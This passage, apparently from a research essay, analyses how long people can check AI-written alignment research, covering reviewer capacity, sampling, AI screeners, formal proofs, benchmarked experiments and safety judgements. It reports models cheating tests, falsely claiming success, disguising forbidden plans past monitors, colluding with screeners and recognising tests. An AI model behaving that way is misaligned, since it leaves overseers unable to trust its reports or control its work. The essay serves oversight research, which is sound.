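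The volume of research also matters. More papers contain more errors and more ways for those errors to depend on one another, and hurried reviewers catch fewer of them. This problem arises only if AI is fast and cheap enough to produce more research than people can read.

Only the last reason, that AI may use arguments people can't follow, clearly depends on a lead in ability. For example, an AI might rely on patterns learned from more data than anyone could read. Leike still finds that people can read and understand what models produce, so this seems to be a future problem.

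Four of the five reasons therefore don't require AI to be better than people. One of the four, volume, is a separate limit. The other three reduce A, the reviewers' advantage at equal ability. If they make A negative for some fuzzy task, reviewers will miss most serious errors in that kind of work before AI matches their ability, and the period when people can check it may never begin.

Bowkis and colleagues don't show that this has happened. Most of their case is argument, and they give no figure for how many errors reviewers miss. They cite high rates of bad behaviour in models from earlier this year. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of samples. But they add that such errors are still relatively easy to catch. Reviewers can also read an AI's full logs and give it the same problem a hundred times,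 which they can't do with a human colleague.

#### Good papers can add up to a bad assessment

Checking every paper correctly would still not be enough. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each give evidence that the next model isn't scheming. The combined evidence is very strong if the papers are independent, but if they all rely on the same theory of how models behave, an error in that theory undermines all ten.

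Suppose that before testing, the model is as likely to be scheming as not, and that each test gives a reassuring result 90% of the time if the model isn't scheming and 30% of the time if it is. Each reassuring result then triples the odds that the model isn't scheming. Ten independent reassuring results multiply those odds by 3¹⁰, or about 59,000, and the chance that the model is scheming falls below 0.002%.

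Now suppose there is a 10% chance that the shared theory is wrong, in which case a scheming model gets reassuring results as often as a safe one. After ten reassuring results, the chance that the model is scheming is about 9%, more than 5,000 times higher. Ten more papers based on the same theory would hardly change that figure. Reviewers could read all 20 papers, find no mistake in any of them and still be far too confident that the model is safe.

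This problem doesn't require a superhuman AI either, and it also occurs in human research. AI makes it worse by producing more papers that share more assumptions. Assisted checking doesn't yet solve it. Debate and similar methods break a question into parts that a person can judge, but Bowkis and colleagues argue that existing methods have no good way to combine the answers when the parts depend on one another.

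### Measuring the reviewers' advantage

No one can yet estimate A or m for people judging alignment research, but experiments could provide the data. Bowkis and colleagues propose giving non-experts work that experts find easy to judge, so that the experts' verdicts can serve as the right answers. Researchers could do this with AI assistants and reviewers of varying ability, and measure how fast the share of errors caught falls as the ability gap widens. Bowkis and colleagues also propose using research projects that finished after a model's training data ends, so that the experimenters have the results but the AI doesn't.

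The simplest way to run such a test is to plant errors, but *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* warns that how well people detect deliberate deception is a poor guide to how well they detect the misleading answers that ordinary training produces. Reviewers who catch 80% of planted errors might catch far fewer of the errors that a model has learned to make because earlier reviewers missed them.

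## When AI produces more work than people can review

Even perfect reviewers can find errors only in work they read. If AI output keeps doubling and the number of reviewers stays the same, people will read a shrinking share of it, even if each piece is easy to follow.

### How quickly a review team falls behind

A hypothetical company has 40 reviewers who each spend 10 hours a week checking alignment research. One item, such as a paper with its code and data, takes eight hours to review, so the team can review 40 × 10 ÷ 8 = 50 items a week. The company's AIs initially produce 50 items a week, and their output doubles every four months.

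| Month | Items per week | Share the team can read | Reviewers needed to read everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 100% | 40 |
| 4 | 100 | 50% | 80 |
| 8 | 200 | 25% | 160 |
| 12 | 400 | 12.5% | 320 |
| 24 | 3,200 | 1.6% | 2,560 |

By the end of the first year, about 6,200 items have piled up unread. The team would need more than two years to read them, even if the AIs produced nothing more.

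If the team can review C items a week, and output starts at Q items a week and doubles every D months, the share that people can read falls to c after

t = D × log₂(C ÷ (c × Q))

months. Because C is inside the logarithm, doubling it adds only one doubling time, which is four months here. The company could do that by hiring 40 more reviewers, doubling their hours or halving the time an item takes. If items get longer and take 16 hours each, the team falls behind four months sooner.

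The company could also refuse to use research that nobody has reviewed. People would then have checked everything it relies on, but after a year the company would be giving up seven-eighths of the research its AIs could do, and its competitors might not follow the same rule.

The doubling time may be shorter than four months. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in mid-August the company's research organisation used 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. Before June the figure was below one, so it doubled about every month and a half, or faster, over the summer. Running time is a poor measure of output, since agents spend some of it on failed attempts and on monitoring other runs. But agents also take up the time of the people who would check them. In more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, somebody had to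 step in at least once.

### Signs of strain in research and code

The mostly volunteer moderators of arXiv, where physicists, mathematicians and computer scientists post papers before peer review, already have this problem. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026) reports that monthly submissions more than doubled in eight years, from 9,869 in September 2016 to 20,569 in September 2024, then nearly doubled again in two years, to 40,363 in September 2026. The September 2026 submissions led to almost 9,000 support tickets. Submissions to the artificial intelligence category grew more than sixfold in the same two years (Avasthi, 2026), which means they doubled at least every nine months or so.

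On 1 October, arXiv limited each submitter to two new papers a month, which Boboris called a stopgap. arXiv received a record 42,152 submissions that month, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). One month is too little to judge the policy by, but there are reasons to expect a weak effect. The limit applies only to the author who submits the paper, so telescoper (2026), a science blogger, expected members of large collaborations to take turns submitting. It also doesn't limit how many people submit. Avasthi objects that arXiv is basing how much science enters the record each month on how much time its moderators have, instead of on how much science people do. A company that refused to use unreviewed research would likewise be limiting the research it used to what its reviewers had time to check.

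Some errors that get through are easy to find. ChatAI reports that researchers at Columbia University looked for invented references in 2.5 million biomedical papers. The researchers found such references in one of every 2,828 papers in 2023 and one of every 277 in early 2026, about ten times the rate. Anyone can expose an invented reference by looking it up, so the rise suggests that people aren't checking, rather than that they can't.

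#### Passing the tests is not enough

Automatic tests could greatly reduce the need for human review if passing them meant that the work was good. To check whether it does, METR (2026) had four open-source maintainers, who decide which code changes their projects accept, review 296 changes written by AI agents. Nearly all of the changes had passed automatic tests. The maintainers did not know whether a person or an AI had written each one. After adjusting for the maintainers' inconsistency, METR estimated that they would have rejected about half of the changes that passed. Some changes were only untidy, but others broke other code or failed to fix the problem. The agents dated from 2024 and 2025 and had no chance to revise their work, so today's agents would probably do better.

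The adjustment was necessary because the maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that their projects had already accepted, and approved only 68% of them. If reviewers send back sound work that often, and each resubmission needs a full review, a sound item takes about 1.5 reviews on average (1 ÷ 0.68). The team of 40 would then clear 34 sound items a week instead of 50.

Reviews at software companies also seem to be taking longer. *Agentic Code Review*, by the software engineer Osmani, cites March 2026 data on 22,000 developers from Faros AI, which sells tools for measuring software teams. As teams went from low to high use of AI, the defect rate per developer rose from 9% to 54% and the median duration of a review rose by 441.5%, though average review time only about doubled. These durations probably include time spent waiting for a reviewer, so the increases may reflect longer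 queues more than slower reading. Teams that adopted AI heavily may also have differed in other ways.

By June, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged, according to Fortune (2026). HotHardware's *Claude Is Rapidly Building Its Own AI Successor* reports that some staff felt human review was becoming a bottleneck. Anthropic now has an automated Claude reviewer look at every proposed change.

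### What a random sample can and cannot do

When people can't read everything, they can read a random sample. After a year, the team of 40 reads one item in eight, so any one flawed item has a 7/8 chance of escaping. If there are three flawed items, the chance that all of them escape is

(7/8)³ ≈ 0.67

or 67%. There would have to be 23 flawed items before the team had a 95% chance of reading at least one of them. These figures also assume that reviewers spot every flaw in what they read. If they spot half, the chance that all three escape rises to 82%.

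A sample is much better at measuring how often the AI goes wrong. If 20 of the 200 items the team reads in four weeks are flawed, the true error rate is probably between 6% and 14%. That range is about the same whether the sample comes from 1,600 items or 80,000, so people can keep measuring an AI's error rate long after they have stopped reading most of its work. The error rate helps a company decide whether to keep using an AI for some kind of research, but it doesn't show whether a particular unread result is right.

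Partial checking can also deter carelessness. CERN Courier (2026) reports that authors who post unchecked AI output on arXiv now risk a year's suspension if moderators find unmistakable evidence, such as references to papers that don't exist. With a limit of two papers a month, an author who submits as many as allowed would lose 24 submissions to a suspension, so a one-in-eight chance of detection means losing three on average. An AI has no career to protect. Its developer can penalise it in training for the flaws that people find, but this may teach it to make the ones they miss.

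### Choosing what to read

Reviewers can do better than checking a random sample if they know where errors are likely or would do the most harm. A company could require full review of anything that changes how it trains or monitors its next model, and let people skim exploratory results that nobody has built on. It could also leave any work that a computer can check, such as formal proofs, to computers. Sorting works best when it relies on a plain fact about each item, such as which system it affects. If the AI decides which of its own results are important, people have to trust the judgment they meant to check.

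AI can also look for likely errors. Suppose 40 of the 400 items in a week are flawed, and an AI screener flags 80% of the flawed items and 5% of the sound ones. That makes 32 flawed and 18 sound items, which add up to the 50 that people can read. They find 32 flawed items, compared with an average of five in a random sample of 50.

The team now depends on the screener continuing to catch 80% of flaws. To test this, it has to spend some of its review time on items the screener passed. Ten such reviews a week would find about three flaws in three months. If the screener caught only 40%, they would find eight or nine. So the team might need three months to notice that its screener had become half as good, and by then output would have grown by about two-thirds.

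Real screeners may fall far short of 80%. Anthropic's automated reviewer catches roughly a third of bugs before they reach production, according to Winsome Marketing. Catching a third of bugs offsets about 0.6 of a doubling in output, or about ten weeks of growth at the pace assumed here. Screeners should improve along with the models they run on. After auditing coding benchmarks, OpenAI wrote that flaws in such tests had recently become easier to detect.

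Improving an AI screener doesn't necessarily make it independent of the model whose work it checks. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni et al., 2026), a survey of AI systems that carry out research, explains that language models tend to give higher scores to text they find predictable, including their own. Using a panel of different models reduces this bias only to the extent that the models really differ. Ding and colleagues put more trust in checks that the model that wrote the work can't influence, such as running the code or comparing a prediction with data the model has never seen. They describe an audit in which a research agent claimed success on all eight of its tasks, though none had been verified.

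A worse possibility is that the screener and the author cooperate. Ding and colleagues cite experiments in which models colluded when they had a secret way to do so, and argue that an observer who sees only agreement can't rule out collusion. A company worried about scheming would be unwise to use copies of the same model to write and screen safety research.

### A person in the loop may not be checking

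Reviewers with too much to read can also ask an AI to explain the work. Dan Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote in his *Personal Statement on AI Risk* that human researchers are "losing the ability and the will" to take real ownership of research that models drive. In *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*, Kokotajlo (2026) quoted Selsam's admission that he barely looks at raw code any more and struggles to engage deeply with the models' explanations throughout the day. The Decoder reported that one Anthropic employee had not written any code for about five months. People who study AI risk also use AI to check their work. METR's July note calculating how much coding help speeds up Anthropic's researchers carries a notice that Claude had checked the mathematics but no second person had.

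These are individual accounts, and Selsam was arguing that the risk is serious. He also thinks people still do much of the work of designing and interpreting experiments. Nobody seems to have measured how often staff approve work based only on an AI's explanation, and company records would not show it. Ding and colleagues point out that if a system records only whether a reviewer accepted something, careful approval and rubber-stamping look the same.

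A survey of AI research systems concludes that human oversight is another "verification stage whose reliability must itself be established". Almost all the systems it discusses keep a person somewhere in the process, but the developers often don't specify what that person checks or sees. In one study cited in the survey, people gave a coding agent feedback based only on its output, and the agent never completed a full task because the bugs were in code and internal states that the people could not see. It began to make progress when the feedback also drew on the code. Reviewers of published research systems often lack similar information. Of the 24 working systems in the survey, 83% had released code, but only 38% had released the random seeds or logs needed to reproduce a run.

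A company could run the planted-error test inside its normal review queue. It would mix in items with known verdicts, as METR did with the 47 human changes, and check whether reviewers judge those items less accurately as the queue grows.

### Reviewing only the results that matter

On one view, most research doesn't need full review, because a decision to release a model depends on a few results. People could study those closely and check a sample of the rest. The number of such decisions also grows far more slowly than the number of papers.

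In February 2026, Anthropic argued in a risk report that there was very little catastrophic risk from Claude Opus 4.6, or a less capable Anthropic model, automating research. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* says that most of the company's autonomy tests had become too easy for the models, so it relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. Anyone could read 16 answers in an afternoon, so the amount of reading was not an obstacle to review. METR (2026) examined the whole argument and found in May that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. This is a point in favour of full review, because outside reviewers found the weakness when they could read everything.

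Anthropic's next risk report shows how long this can take. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models as of 15 July was low, but thought they had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. METR published that view on 5 November, 16 weeks after that date. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, the best models' time horizon would have doubled by then.

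METR did the review during its eleven weeks at Anthropic, which came to about 1,100 hours of staff time. The imaginary team of 40 could review nearly 140 ordinary items in that many staff hours. Even so, Lorica notes that METR lacked unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems and unreleased models. METR also found that much of the evidence it saw had several plausible interpretations.

Companies have not shown that they will wait that long for a verdict. After AI agents compromised its research infrastructure in July, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. Kokotajlo told the Senate that METR was allowed to investigate only one of several such incidents and had six days on site.

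The few decisive results may also depend on many others. If a safety decision depends on five results, each of those on five earlier ones, and each of those on five more, there are 155 items to review, about three weeks' work for the team. One more layer makes it 780 items and nearly 16 weeks. Reviewers can stop early where they can test a result directly without relying on the work behind it. Where they can't, somebody has to decide which earlier results matter, and the list of results won't include experiments the AIs should have run but didn't.

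## Which kinds of alignment work stay checkable longest

AI systems are far above human level at some tasks and below it at others, so a single date for the end of human checking doesn't make sense. A model that proves a theorem no mathematician could prove may still choose a poor measure of success for an ordinary experiment.

People's ability to check work also varies by kind of work, but in a different pattern. They can confirm a proof they could never have found, because a computer can check every step. But they may be unable to tell whether a one-page argument about a future model is right, even if any of them could have written it. The period in which people can check the work therefore starts and ends at different times for each kind. If people could check proofs for ten years and safety judgements for none, the five-year average would be wrong for both.

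### How uneven AI's abilities are

In *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), METR applied its task-length measure to existing benchmarks. The best models of the time had 50% horizons of about one to three hours or more on science questions, competition mathematics and programming. Their horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter on tasks that required operating a computer by looking at its screen. Across all the domains, the longest horizon was more than 100 times the shortest.

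With a 100-fold gap, the weaker ability would need 6.6 doublings to reach the stronger one's present level. That would take two years at 3.6 months per doubling, or almost four years at seven months. This assumes that the weaker ability grows as fast as METR's software horizon. METR found broadly similar growth for screen-based tasks and programming, but much slower growth for self-driving.

The comparison covers only domains where someone can count successes, so it leaves out the work that is hardest to check. Two of METR's November 2026 tasks come closer to that work. Kinniment and colleagues asked models to design new AI evaluations and to score philosophical arguments. Neither task has an answer key, so people have to decide what counts as a good answer.

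METR's researchers graded the evaluations that the models designed and considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review. But the same article reports that METR now rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on this task, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year ago. Both can be true if a borderline design is competent but nobody would choose to run it. The models improved a lot in a year, though the scale is too coarse to calculate a doubling time.

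#### Scoring philosophical arguments

METR (2026) used a collection of rated arguments to test Opus 5.5 in September, and the November task probably draws on the same collection. *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) describes the collection, which contains 951 critiques of positions in ethics, decision theory, AI safety and other fields. Experts rated each critique for how central its target is to the position, how badly it damages that target, how correct and clear it is, and how good it is overall. A model's score depends on how well its own ratings of the critiques agree with the experts' ratings.

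One of the positions is an attempt to derive a moral conclusion from purely factual premises. The premises are that Aunt Dahlia believes Bertie ought to marry Madeline and that all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true, and the conclusion is that Bertie ought to marry Madeline. One critique is that the first premise already contains an "ought". Three experts gave this critique overall ratings of 0, 0 and 0.05, because the premise only reports what somebody believes. Claude Opus 4 gave it 0.9. Another critique is that the "ought" is hidden in the claim that all of her beliefs are true, and the experts rated it between 0.95 and 1.

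Cooper and colleagues compare every pair of critiques of the same position. A model loses nothing for ranking a pair in the same order as the expert. If it reverses them, it loses the difference between the expert's two ratings. Reversing the two critiques above therefore costs about 1, whereas reversing critiques that the expert rated 0.35 and 0.30 costs only 0.05. Averaged over the dataset, the losses were:

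| Judge | Average loss |
|---|---|
| Random ratings | 0.173 |
| GPT-4 (January 2024 version) | 0.152 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 (August 2025) | 0.090 |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 0.080 |

GPT-5 avoided a little over half of the loss that random ratings would produce. Letting models reason at length before answering made little difference, although it helps greatly in mathematics and coding. Cooper and colleagues suspect that companies train this reasoning mainly on problems with checkable answers, and that the skill doesn't carry over. Newsroom America reports that models were still worse than people at scoring arguments in METR's November test.

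These scores may overstate the models' ability. Critiques written by AI are weak more often than the others, and long ones by the researchers are almost always strong, so a model could score well by recognising the style. The standard also comes largely from one person, Emery Cooper, who rated 946 of the 951 critiques, though she reviewed her largest disagreements with the best models.

Neither task can show how far AI has surpassed its human graders. A model that judged arguments better than Cooper would lose points wherever she was wrong and didn't realise it. A model might design a better evaluation than METR's researchers could, but they would still have to recognise that it was better. Tests like these can help date the start of the checkable period for judgement, but not its end.

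### Proofs

AI is now well ahead of most people at proving theorems. Weinberg (2026) reports in *Those OpenAI Math Results* that OpenAI released 722 manuscripts in October 2026, with 337 results on open mathematical problems. The average result took about three hours of computing. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz found the manuscripts so badly written that people couldn't read them without AI help, though she thought there was a lot to learn from them.

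People can know that a formal proof is valid even if they can't read it. In early November, the startup Physical Superintelligence proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, a long-open problem in quantum computing theory. According to The Quantum Insider (2026), its research system ran on an unreleased Anthropic model and found the proof on the third day. Scott Aaronson, one of the two people the conjecture is named after, wrote on his blog that the proof has a certificate from Lean, a program that checks each step of a formal proof. Human experts have also read and understood the proof, but Lean's check doesn't depend on their understanding it.

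People still have to decide what the theorem means. The conjecture concerns polynomials of low degree whose inputs are bits and whose values always lie between 0 and 1. If such a polynomial's value varies noticeably from input to input, then changing some single bit must have a noticeable effect on it. Lean can confirm that this follows from the definitions. To learn something about quantum computers, people need three more steps:

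- They have to confirm that the formal definitions of "low degree" and "noticeable effect" match the ones they had in mind.
- They need a link from polynomials to computers. If a quantum computer reads its data T times, its chance of answering "yes" is a polynomial of degree at most 2T. Mathematicians proved this long ago, and Lean could check it too.
- They have to decide whether the result answers their question. It implies that, for yes-or-no questions on most random inputs, a quantum computer can't manage with exponentially fewer reads than an ordinary one. It doesn't rule out large speedups on problems with special structure, such as factoring.

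The steps for this theorem are manageable because experts had already agreed on the definitions and on why the question mattered. Alignment research often lacks agreement on either. Suppose an AI proves that no model trained in a certain way will deceive its users, but defines deception as stating something the model believes to be false. Lean accepts the proof, but the model can still mislead people with true statements, as assistants trained on human approval have learned to do.

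David Demitri Africa, an alignment researcher, thinks the main obstacle is this step from a vague worry to an exact question. In *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?* (Africa, 2026), he gives the example of a "persona", the character a model seems to adopt. Researchers could define it as a cluster in the model's internal activity, a hidden variable behind its behaviour, or a state it tends to return to. A theorem about one of these may not hold for the others. In three of the five research agendas he considers, people haven't yet found the right exact questions.

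Greater AI ability alone wouldn't stop people from confirming proofs, because the same small program can check them however capable the AI is. People would lose the ability to check this work if the statements and definitions became too long or strange to read, or if they let the AI choose the definitions without reviewing them. Proofs will therefore probably stay checkable longest, but they are only a small part of alignment research.

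### Experiments with a fixed measure

AI agents already do better than people on some alignment problems when people set the measure of success in advance. The agents did so in Wen and colleagues' weak-to-strong experiment, though they also found ways to cheat.

Anthropic's August experiment on reducing ten kinds of bad behaviour was larger and had stronger safeguards. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) assigned five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 to each behaviour and gave them up to 48 hours to reduce it in small open models. The agents read the literature, proposed a training method, trained a model for about half an hour on one chip and submitted it for scoring.

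For each behaviour, three to five benchmarks set the score. On each benchmark, the result is the share of the gap to a perfect score that the method closes:

closed = (new score − old score) ÷ (1 − old score)

The agents then tried to raise the geometric mean of these shares. A method that closes 90% of the gap on two benchmarks and none of it on a third has an ordinary average of 60% but a geometric mean of zero. Agents therefore couldn't succeed by improving on the easy benchmarks and ignoring a hard one. Using several benchmarks mattered because methods that agents tuned to only one didn't generalise.

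The agents never saw the test questions. One AI monitor read their code for forbidden shortcuts, and another checked that the code matched a short paper explaining the agent's method. The agent had to write this paper before it saw any results, so it couldn't invent a justification afterwards. An additional benchmark, which the agents didn't know about, tested whether the gains were real, and the top-scoring method improved on the untrained model there for all ten behaviours. Methods also kept their gains on models up to 4.7 times as large, and they reduced the bad behaviour in almost all of the simulated conversations.

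#### Comparison with researchers

Chen and colleagues paid 28 researchers, who had worked in AI safety for two and a half years on average, to propose methods for seven of the ten behaviours. They had up to eight hours each. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. An agent cost about $4 an hour and a researcher $150.

The comparison favoured the agents, because their best result came from roughly 150 attempts, while the researchers couldn't revise their ideas. On three of the seven behaviours, no human idea both scored above zero and preserved the model's general abilities, so the human baseline was low.

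Picking the best of many attempts also inflates the score. If 150 methods were equally good and each score had a random error of three points, the highest score would be about eight points too high on average. People can remove this inflation by retesting the winner on new data, as Chen and colleagues did with the simulated conversations.

A more direct test of the researchers' value compared 30 runs in which the agents started from a researcher's idea with 30 in which they chose their own direction. Both groups did about equally well. For this kind of work, people seem to contribute most by choosing what to measure.

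#### Gaming the measure

Of the 39 methods that Anthropic's transcript monitor flagged for cheating, 26 resubmitted the same model in the hope of a lucky score. One agent called this "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". In other cases, agents built training data that imitated the benchmark, or they disguised a forbidden plan to get it past the reviewer. None of the methods that Chen and colleagues report involved cheating. But they note that their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection, and a model with a stronger drive to score well might have tried harder.

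When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected a higher rate of cheating than for any public model it had evaluated with the same standard set-up. In one case, the model put code into an intermediate submission to reveal hidden tests. The measured time horizon depended heavily on how METR treated runs that involved cheating. People can use a fixed measure to check a model's work only while they can tell real successes from fake ones.

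A fixed measure also reduces how much people have to read. The hypothetical team of 40 reviewers, each spending 10 hours a week on reviews, can get through 50 eight-hour items a week, so reviewing all 1,601 of the agents' methods would take 32 weeks. With the scores, the team can study just the ten winners, which would take about a day.

People could no longer check this kind of work if agents learned to cheat in ways that both the monitors and the hidden tests missed, or if the important failures no longer had benchmarks. Chen and colleagues expect some of these failures to be new, or too rare in today's models for anyone to have built a test. Others may appear only after an agent has worked for days, so each attempt would take days instead of half an hour. People could still check such experiments, but they would get far fewer results before they had to make a decision.

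### Interpreting experiments and looking inside models

Chen and colleagues' own data show how a correct measurement can mislead. More complex methods tended to score higher, but agents produced both their most complex and their best methods late in a run, after many rounds of improvement. Among methods from the same stage, the link between complexity and score was weaker or even reversed. Rerunning the experiments would have confirmed the overall link without revealing that it was a poor reason to build complex methods.

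AI is weaker at this kind of judgement than at raising a score. In June, METR (2026) gave Claude Mythos 5 an open-ended research task, and the model chose poor measures of success and misjudged which information mattered. In September, METR (2026) found that Mythos 5's successor, Mythos 5.2, was much better at verifiable tasks, but still thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research and development.

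Africa makes a similar distinction within interpretability, the study of models' internal workings. Researchers train a tool called a sparse autoencoder to split a model's activity into "features", patterns that may each represent a concept. In March, he expected AI to take over nearly all well-specified technical work like this within six to 12 months. Working out what a feature represents is harder to automate, because nobody can write down the right answer in advance.

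Experiments can still test an interpretation. Suppose an AI reports that a feature represents deception, and strengthening the feature makes a model lie more. The feature might instead represent playing a character, which can also lead to lies. A reviewer can check by having the model tell an openly fictional story. If the feature is just as active, the deception label is probably wrong. The reviewer can also require the AI to record its predictions before each experiment, much as Chen and colleagues' agents wrote their papers before seeing scores. If each prediction had only a 50% chance of coming true under a rival explanation, five in a row would come true about 3% of the time.

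Testing an interpretation against its rivals works only for rivals that somebody has thought of. People could no longer check interpretations if the AI's explanations relied on concepts they couldn't turn into predictions, or if the model behaved differently because it detected the tests. They also couldn't check any claim that can be tested only on a future, more dangerous model.

Africa's account of work on debate at Google DeepMind suggests that progress here may be slow. Strong teams with access to automation still ran into unexpected problems, such as AI jurors whose mistakes were too similar. Slow progress would give people more time before AI matches them at this work, but also less help checking it.

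### Conceptual arguments and safety judgements

Carlsmith's 2025 essay on automating alignment research separates three kinds of research by how people can evaluate them. The first can be judged by whether it improves a number. The second, ordinary science, can be tested with experiments, even if people have to interpret the results. The third is conceptual research, where neither experiments nor formal proofs help much, so people have to think the arguments through. Einstein's theory of relativity took deep conceptual thinking, but it doesn't count as conceptual research in this sense because physicists could test its predictions.

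Carlsmith is more hopeful about ordinary science because people have a decent record of judging it, and because companies that want AI to do biology or physics have to solve the same evaluation problems. People have a worse record of judging work that resembles philosophy or forecasting, and companies have less reason to improve that record.

Critics reply that the boundary is less clear. One describes two repeatable measurements of how long the brain takes to reabsorb a chemical signal, one of about a millisecond and the other about ten. He argues that one measurement relied on the false assumption that the chemical was reabsorbed as soon as it left the gap between neurons. Repeating both experiments would confirm both numbers, so to find the error, someone first has to suspect that one of them doesn't measure what it was thought to measure. An AI trained only on experimental results may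 never learn to suspect such errors.

Carlsmith answers that people can test the suspicion once somebody raises it, which is a good reason to classify the example as ordinary science. But being able to test it doesn't help if nobody raises it, and a reviewer can't easily tell whether an AI has overlooked something. So part of the difficulty of conceptual research also affects experiments.

Another critic would rank work by how hard it is to verify instead of dividing it into categories. He argues that some scientists recognise a correct idea early from indirect evidence, then collect more evidence until the doubters have to concede. He thinks philosophers can't settle disputes this way, so bad ideas survive and people never agree on whose judgement to trust. If he is right, more time wouldn't necessarily help reviewers who disagreed about an AI's conceptual work.

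Cooper and colleagues are more hopeful. They argue that people can agree on whether a particular objection succeeds without agreeing on the final answer. The experts disagreed little about Aunt Dahlia, whatever they thought about morality in general. Reviewers could therefore check a long argument one objection at a time. But a company deciding whether to release a model needs the final answer, and has to weigh objections that support different answers.

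Some developers want software to help with this. *Building AI That Can Do Philosophy Better Than Us* (Clay, 2026) describes a prototype that divides philosophical arguments into premises, records the objections to each and checks formalised arguments in Lean. This would make it easier to see which premise a conclusion depends on. But Lean would accept the argument about Aunt Dahlia, because its conclusion follows from its premises. Somebody would still have to notice that the argument mistakenly treats one of those premises as purely factual.

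How much this matters depends on how much of alignment is conceptual. In *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, Carlsmith (2026) says he thinks AIs will face philosophical questions that people can't answer for them, though he rejects the idea that people must build an AI they would trust to rule the universe. According to Africa, Carlsmith also thinks people could verify a safety case, the overall argument that a model is safe, through several independent lines of evidence. If Carlsmith is right, people could rely mostly on experiments. Others suspect that aligning a superintelligence will require arguments no person could have produced, in which case reviewers would have to judge those arguments directly.

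Human checking of safety judgements may already be unreliable, since nobody knows how often reviewers approve a wrong one. It would clearly be over once reviewers found an AI's wrong arguments as persuasive as its right ones.

### The four kinds of work compared

| Kind of work | AI's level in late 2026 | How people can check it | What would end checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proofs | Solves open problems that people couldn't | A program checks each step, and people read the statement | People can't understand the definitions, or stop reading them |
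| Experiments with a fixed measure | Beats researchers' one-off ideas on some problems | Hidden tests, fresh data and a search for cheating | Undetected cheating, or no benchmark for the failures that matter |
| Interpretation of experiments and models' inner workings | Useful, but sometimes chooses poor measures or misses what matters | New experiments that separate rival explanations | Claims that people can't turn into tests, or models that recognise the tests |
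| Conceptual arguments and safety judgements | Below people at scoring arguments | Reviewers judge objections and weigh the evidence | Wrong arguments persuade as well as right ones |

The rows are ordered by how long each kind of work will probably stay checkable, longest first. The order of the two middle rows is less certain, because if agents become very good at gaming scores, people might find it easier to check an interpretation with a new experiment than to trust an old benchmark.

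### Does AI's weak judgement keep people in charge for longer?

As long as AI is poor at choosing measures and weighing evidence, people have to do both, which may keep them in charge of the research. Chen and colleagues' experiment gives this some support, since people chose the ten behaviours and the benchmarks. In March, Africa expected no major change in AI's ability to turn worries into exact questions over the next 18 months, to September 2027. He also reported one person's guess that people's research judgement might no longer be better than AI's by the end of 2026, which he considered highly speculative.

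But people can be in charge of the work without being able to check it. If AI has weak research judgement, the period when its safety work is useful and people can still check it starts later, and perhaps ends later too. If AI becomes useful for safety judgements two years later than expected, the period gets longer only if its end is delayed by more than two years. The end may not be delayed at all if reviewers fail because there is too much to read or because the writing is persuasive, since AI can write a lot, and write persuasively, without good research judgement.

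AI's weak judgement also makes people the slowest part of the process. Suppose a project takes 100 days, of which people spend 20 judging the results, and AI cuts the other 80 days to 8. The project now takes 28 days, and judging takes up 71% of them. Each day of checking the company skips now shortens the project by almost 4%, compared with 1% before.

The weakness might not last long. METR's ratings of AI-designed evaluations rose from clearly inadequate to borderline in a year. Africa also warns of sudden jumps, for example if researchers found a way to turn vague claims into testable predictions automatically. He expected AI's progress in well-specified mathematics to lag its progress in experiments by perhaps six to 12 months, but OpenAI released its mathematical results less than seven months after he wrote.

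AI systems' weak judgement probably keeps people involved for longer. But during that time, AI could become much more capable through work on well-defined, measurable problems, while people still have to make the hard safety judgements with little help.

### Is a safety decision only as checkable as its weakest part?

If a decision needs every part to be right, it is less reliable than its weakest part. Suppose a company releases a model on the basis of a theorem, some measured experiments, an interpretation of those experiments and an overall judgement. Reviewers have established that these are right with probabilities of 99%, 95%, 80% and 60%. If the errors are independent, all four are right with probability

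0.99 × 0.95 × 0.80 × 0.60 ≈ 0.45

Making the theorem certain would raise this to only 46%, while raising the judgement from 60% to 80% would raise it to 60%. So better proof checkers can't make up for poor judgement about what the proofs show.

But a company doesn't always need every part. It might avoid disaster if the model is aligned, or if its containment can hold a misaligned model. If the first has a 60% chance and the second an 80% chance, the chance of at least one is 92%, again if they are independent. Containment is also easier to test, because people can have another AI try to break out. They would not be independent if both relied on the same assumption, such as that the model can't recognise a test. If that assumption had a 10% chance of being wrong and both safeguards failed with it, the 92% would fall to about 83%.

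The weakest part of the case also matters more for approving a release than for stopping one, because approval requires good reason to believe that the whole case holds. Reviewers may need only a single clear failure to stop a release, such as a model that sabotages its monitor in a repeatable experiment. People could therefore go on recognising some dangerous models long after they could no longer confirm that a model was safe. This would help only if the company treated an unproven case as a reason to delay release.

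People can also do some of the conceptual work in advance. Before a model exists, they can spend months deciding which experiments would justify releasing it, and argue about the reasons while AI is still weak enough for them to follow every step. The final decision would then depend mostly on measured results. But the agreed tests might not suit a model very different from the ones people had in mind, and somebody would have to judge whether the tests still applied.

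## Combining the parts into an estimate

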